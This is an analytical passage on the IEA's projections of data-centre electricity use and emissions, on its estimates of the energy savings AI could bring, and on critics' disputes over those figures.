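The case file of a 2026 proceeding before Québec's energy regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, includes the whole follow-up report. The report is reasonable background for a regulator, but it contains very little about Québec. Its tables don't list Canada separately, and subtracting the United States from North America leaves about 5 TWh in 2025 and 8 TWh in 2030 for all the region's other countries. A decision about Québec's supply would need the local utility's figures on customers who have signed contracts and started building.

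The projections can also be used to check policy targets. The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. In the Base Case, capacity in Europe as a whole grows from 17 GW in 2025 to 27 GW in 2030, an increase of about 60%. Either the Commission is on course to reach its target and the Base Case is too low for Europe, or reaching the target will require much faster grid connections than Europe has now.

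### Common mistakes in quoting the figures

The most common mistake is to count all data-centre electricity as AI's. For example, PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* attributes 3% of the world's electricity in 2030 to "AI data centres". That is the share of all data centres, about twice the share of AI-focused ones. The article also compares this 3% with 4.4% in the Lift-Off Case as if both were for 2030, but the 4.4% is for 2035.

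Quoting the 2035 figures as forecasts is also wrong. The Headwinds figure rose by a third within a year. Anyone who quotes a 2035 figure should name the case and the edition.

Treating capacity as average load would raise the Base Case's electricity consumption in 2030 from 945 TWh to about 1,980 TWh. The opposite mistake is to size a grid connection for the average load, which is annual consumption divided by the hours in a year. That connection would be too small at busy times.

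Finally, data centres can have a large effect on a particular grid even if they use only 3% of the world's electricity, as they already do in Ireland and Virginia. They account for about 5% of the growth in electricity demand to 2030 in emerging and developing economies, but more than 20% in advanced economies, where demand had hardly grown for decades. The effect on prices or reliability depends on how much spare capacity the local grid has and who pays for new lines, neither of which can be inferred from a world total.

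## The report's estimates of emissions and of the energy AI could save

Data centres burn little fuel themselves, so most of their emissions come from the power plants that supply them. In the Base Case, their electricity use grows by 777 TWh between 2024 and 2035. The IEA expects renewables to supply about 450 TWh more by then, gas 175 TWh more, and nuclear about the same as gas. Those increases add up to roughly 800 TWh, so coal can supply very little of the growth over the whole period. Coal plays a larger role before 2030 because few new reactors can start up by then. Renewables supply half of the extra electricity to 2030, according to a news report that Changemakr Asia reposted, and data centres push up both gas and coal generation.

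The IEA estimates that generating electricity for data centres emitted about 180 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2 in 2024, or 0.5% of the world's emissions from burning fuel. In the Base Case, these emissions rise to about 320 Mt by 2030, then fall to 300 Mt in 2035. In the Lift-Off Case, they reach 500 Mt. Data centres' share of global emissions is small, but their emissions grow quickly to 2030, while those of most other sectors fall or barely grow. In the United States, data centres account for 3.3% of national emissions by 2035 in the Base Case.

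These projections depend on electricity getting much cleaner. Dividing emissions by consumption gives about 430 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour in 2024 and about 250 in the 2035 Base Case. At the 2024 rate, the Base Case's 1,193 TWh in 2035 would cause about 515 Mt of emissions, more than the IEA projects for an AI boom. Building gas turbines on site could slow the improvement. By the IEA's figures, a simple gas turbine emits 620 grams per kilowatt-hour, compared with 390 for a more efficient combined-cycle plant and 350 for the average American grid. A developer who installs simple turbines to avoid waiting for a grid connection may therefore use dirtier power than the grid would have supplied.

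In its April 2026 follow-up, the IEA raised its estimate of 2035 emissions by 50 Mt, to about 350 Mt. Base Case demand for 2035 did not change, so the increase probably comes from a dirtier mix of power.

These IEA figures leave out backup generators. *Power-hungry AI data centres seen driving demand for fossil fuels*, from e-mc2.gr, points out that they also leave out the manufacture of chips and of the steel and cement in the buildings.

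### What clean-power contracts do and don't cover

Technology companies often report much lower emissions because they subtract the renewable electricity they have paid for. Many buy it through power purchase agreements, which are long-term contracts for a wind or solar farm's output at a fixed price. The IEA calculates that the companies' renewable contracts were large enough to cover about 20% of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024.

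Even that 20% is an annual total, so it doesn't show what data centres run on hour by hour, including at night. Suppose a data centre draws a steady 100 MW, or 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, and its owner contracts for the same amount of solar power. In the United States, only about 40% of the solar output would arrive when the data centre could use it. The other 525 GWh or so would have to come from the grid, causing about 184,000 tonnes of CO2 at the American average, though the owner could report none in its annual accounts. The surplus solar power would go to other customers at midday and might cut emissions there. The contract may also have paid for a solar farm that nobody would otherwise have built.

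A company can instead match supply and demand hour by hour. The IEA modelled more than 1,000 combinations of wind, solar, batteries and grid power in over 100 regions. In the United States, wind and solar combined, sized to meet a year's demand, covered about 70% of consumption hour by hour. With batteries, a company could reach 80% for about $80 per megawatt-hour, roughly what American industry pays for grid power. Getting close to 100% cost over 50% more than grid power in the United States but only about 5% more in China, where equipment is cheaper.

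### How the IEA estimates the savings

The Widespread Adoption Case, the IEA's estimate of what AI could save elsewhere in the economy, covers only applications that companies had already tried by early 2025. In outline, the calculation for each one is:

energy saved = energy the sector uses × share of it the application reaches × saving where companies use it

The IEA takes the saving per use from published case studies. For the share, it assumes that companies overcome most of today's barriers, such as poor access to data, by 2035, but it still limits uptake where factories or buildings lack the necessary digital equipment. The estimate leaves out inventions that AI might help to make, which could make it too low, and rebound effects, which could make it too high.

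| Sector | Saving in 2035 | Main source of the saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy-intensive industry | about 3 EJ | Finer control of furnaces, kilns and other processes |
| Light industry | 5.2 EJ | Running whole factories more efficiently |
| Transport | over 4.5 EJ | Better routes, driving and maintenance |
| Buildings | about 1.1 EJ (300 TWh) | Smarter heating, cooling and ventilation |

An exajoule (EJ) is about 278 TWh. The IEA converts these savings into 1.4 billion tonnes (Gt) of CO2 in 2035, about 4% of energy-sector emissions. Elsewhere in the report it gives about 5%, which Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quoted.

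The IEA assumes that AI can cut energy use by 2–6% in heavy industries such as steel and cement. ArcelorMittal used AI to cut energy use by 3% at a steel plant in Luxembourg and is aiming for around 5% at one in Belgium. A cement plant in Czechia cut its energy use by 2.2%. Such companies already watch their energy bills closely and have sensors throughout their plants, so it seems plausible that many would adopt AI and that each would save a little.

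Light industry, which makes products such as electronics and machinery, contributes more to the total, but the evidence is weaker. The IEA cites improvements of 25–42% in energy intensity at factories run by Siemens, Nvidia and Schneider Electric. These companies sell industrial technology, so they have a strong incentive to make their own factories showcases. The factories also adopted robotics and digital twins (virtual copies of a plant) at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much energy AI software alone would save in an ordinary factory.

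The IEA estimates that AI could save around 8% of the energy used in light industry. That would be the result if, for example, AI were applied to 40% of the sector's energy use and saved 20% of it. If AI saved only 10% of it, the total saving would fall from 5.2 EJ to 2.6 EJ. The IEA describes uptake as high in machinery and transport equipment and lower in mining and wood products. It doesn't give the percentages, and Annex A has tables only for data centres, so readers can reproduce the IEA's demand figures but not its savings estimates.

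About two-thirds of the emissions saved in industry come from using less electricity, mostly in light industry. The cleaner the grid is by 2035, the smaller these savings are, because each kilowatt-hour saved avoids less CO2.

The estimate that AI could save 300 TWh in buildings has a firmer basis. Over half of commercial floorspace in advanced economies already has automated heating and cooling controls, so owners can often add AI without buying much equipment. A Swedish company that manages more than 600 schools saved around 10% of their electricity this way. Its software reads nearly 10,000 sensors and calculates new settings for each building every 15 minutes. The IEA's 300 TWh is only 5% of the electricity that buildings use for heating and cooling, because most homes have no suitable controls.

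The 1.4 Gt excludes some of the report's best-known numbers, including the 175 GW of extra capacity that grid operators could get from existing power lines. That figure is the top of a range that starts at 115 GW. Cold or windy weather cools a line, so it can safely carry more power than its fixed limit allows, typically 20–30% more for about 90% of the year. The extra capacity helps connect data centres and wind farms, but it isn't an energy saving, and the IEA acknowledges that adjusting the limit to the weather doesn't necessarily need AI. AI mainly helps operators decide how to use the spare capacity.

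The IEA also leaves power plants out of the 1.4 Gt. It estimates that AI could avoid another 850 Mt of CO2 by making fossil-fuel plants more efficient. But it counts extending power plants' lives by four years as a cost saving, and those plants include 170 GW of coal. Keeping the coal plants open could add emissions if cleaner plants would otherwise have replaced them.

### Do the savings outweigh the emissions?

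The IEA estimates the potential savings at nearly five times data-centre emissions in the Base Case. *AI and climate change*, the IEA's web version of the analysis, gives a ratio of four, as does the revised figure of 350 Mt.

However, the data-centre emissions are what the IEA expects if current trends continue, while the savings are what could happen if companies and governments removed a long list of obstacles. The IEA says there is "no existing momentum" towards adoption on that scale, and warns that without that momentum the total effect could still be marginal in 2035.

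The comparison overstates AI's emissions by counting those of all data centres. But it is less favourable to AI for electricity alone, since the savings in light industry and buildings come to about 1,000 TWh, less than the 1,193 TWh that data centres use in 2035. The CO2 savings exceed data-centre emissions by so much partly because they also include emissions from fuel that vehicles and factories would have burned directly.

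The IEA calculates that AI applications would offset the Base Case emissions if they reached about a third of energy-intensive industry, a quarter of high-tech industry and 15% of other light industry. If emissions were 350 Mt instead of 300 Mt, those shares would have to rise by about a sixth, to roughly 39%, 29% and 18%. In early 2025 fewer than 20% of industrial companies had introduced AI tools, and many of those had probably not rolled them out across all their plants. Offsetting these emissions by 2035 therefore looks possible but far from assured, and the calculation assumes that the savings reported in case studies are accurate.

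Efficiency gains can also cause rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper. For example, the IEA cites estimates that self-driving cars could use over 20% less fuel than conventional cars. If cheap, comfortable rides led people to travel 25% further by car, a 20% saving would disappear. Passengers who gave up buses and trains would add to the increase in car travel.

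AI could also raise emissions by making oil cheaper. The IEA estimates that a fall of $10 a barrel would add as much to emissions as 20 million cars produce. The $10 fall is only an illustration, and it is large compared with what AI could save on a new deepwater oil project, which is up to 10% of the cost, or about $2.50 a barrel.

The IEA charts a low and a high rebound effect but does not estimate an upper limit. To reduce the savings to 350 Mt, rebound would have to cancel three-quarters of them at full uptake, or half of them at half uptake. Nobody knows whether the real effect will be that large, so the IEA's figures can't establish that AI will reduce emissions overall.

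### The dispute over "overstated"

The IEA concluded that fears of AI speeding up climate change "appear overstated". In an article for the Italian energy website RiEnergia, IEA authors added that hopes of AI solving the emissions problem alone also appear overstated. Axios mentioned only the fears in its headline, but its article made clear that the IEA saw AI as neither a climate devil nor a saviour.

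Claude Turmes, a former energy minister of Luxembourg and Green member of the European Parliament, attacked the report in the Guardian on the day it came out. According to The Next Web (2025), he accused the IEA of making "a welcome gift to the new Trump administration and the tech companies" instead of advising governments on how to regulate data centres. The IEA lists Turmes among the report's reviewers, though that clearly doesn't mean he endorsed it.

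He has a point about the advice. In the foreword, Birol recommends a suitable mix of power sources, faster investment in grids, efficient and flexible data centres, and more dialogue with the industry, but he doesn't suggest limiting data centres' growth. The report does describe existing rules, such as Germany's efficiency standards for new data centres, but mostly as a survey. The companies' involvement is a good reason to check the favourable claims carefully, but it isn't evidence that they changed any numbers. A report written to please them would be unlikely to stress that nothing is currently driving the savings.

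For *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), the climate analyst Ketan Joshi reviewed eight sources, including two chapters of the IEA report and several Microsoft and Google publications, and collected 154 claims about AI cutting emissions. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic work, and 36% cited nothing. Joshi traced the IEA's statement that AI could avoid up to 50% of construction waste to the website of a cost-estimating company, which offered no primary evidence. The IEA's source for a 5% fuel saving at the cruise operator Carnival was a website with no named authors.

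These references are embarrassing for an agency whose numbers governments rely on, but they don't disprove the 1.4 Gt estimate. The IEA's savings in buildings come mainly from heating and cooling, not construction waste, and Carnival is one of several shipping examples. Joshi counted written claims and deliberately left the gigatonne modelling out of his coding, so his results are a reason to distrust the case studies used in the model, but he didn't test the model.

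His stronger argument concerns the type of AI behind the claims. He classed 97% of them as "traditional" AI, such as forecasting and image recognition, and only four concerned general-purpose chatbots, but generative AI accounts for most of AI's expected electricity use. Joshi cites Schneider Electric scenarios in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. If a cement plant can save fuel with a small predictive model, its savings don't justify a giant data centre built for chatbots and video generation.

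The line between the two groups is less clear than Joshi suggests. He put narrow uses of generative AI, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, in the traditional group. The IEA notes that large language models have made manufacturers more interested in industrial AI generally, so the growth of chatbots may speed up some of the useful applications. But that link is much weaker than the one implied by a chart that shows all of AI's savings beside all data-centre emissions.

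Other researchers are far more optimistic than the IEA. According to Joshi, Nicholas Stern and colleagues, writing in *npj Climate Action* in 2025, estimated a net cut of 36% by 2035 in the emissions they measured. This figure isn't directly comparable with the IEA's 4% because the two percentages have different bases. Still, such a wide gap suggests that the estimates depend more on assumptions about adoption than on observations.

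The report already contains most of the IEA's reply to its critics. It calls its approach exploratory, describes the Widespread Adoption Case as ambitious, and warns that rebound effects could cancel the savings. The IEA also says on its website that AI "is not a silver bullet". But Joshi quotes a video presentation in which the agency claimed that the potential emission cuts would "far outweigh" data centres' emissions even with rebound effects, which is more than its analysis can support.

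Data centres are unlikely to be a main cause of climate change by 2035, because they cause well under 2% of energy-related emissions even in the Lift-Off Case. This narrow version of the IEA's conclusion doesn't depend on the savings from AI. But data centres are still adding to emissions while the world is trying to cut them.

### Uptake since the report

The IEA's 2026 follow-up estimated that AI could save more than 13 EJ by 2035, around 3% of the world's final energy use, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The sector figures in the first edition, published a year earlier, add up to about the same amount.

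The follow-up names a lack of digital skills as the main barrier. A factory needs people who understand both its machinery and the software, and energy companies have to compete with technology companies to hire them. Equipment is also a problem, since only 5–20% of buildings in developing economies outside China typically have smart meters.

Grid operators face obstacles to using AI besides a lack of skills and equipment. The IEA surveyed operators in 13 countries for the original report and found that nearly 70% used AI to plan maintenance, but only 23% used it to run the grid in real time, where the benefits could be greatest. Their caution is reasonable because a bad decision can cause a blackout, the output of AI systems sometimes violates physical limits, and regulators require operators to explain their actions. Better training would help with some of this, but operators will also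 need AI systems whose decisions can be explained.
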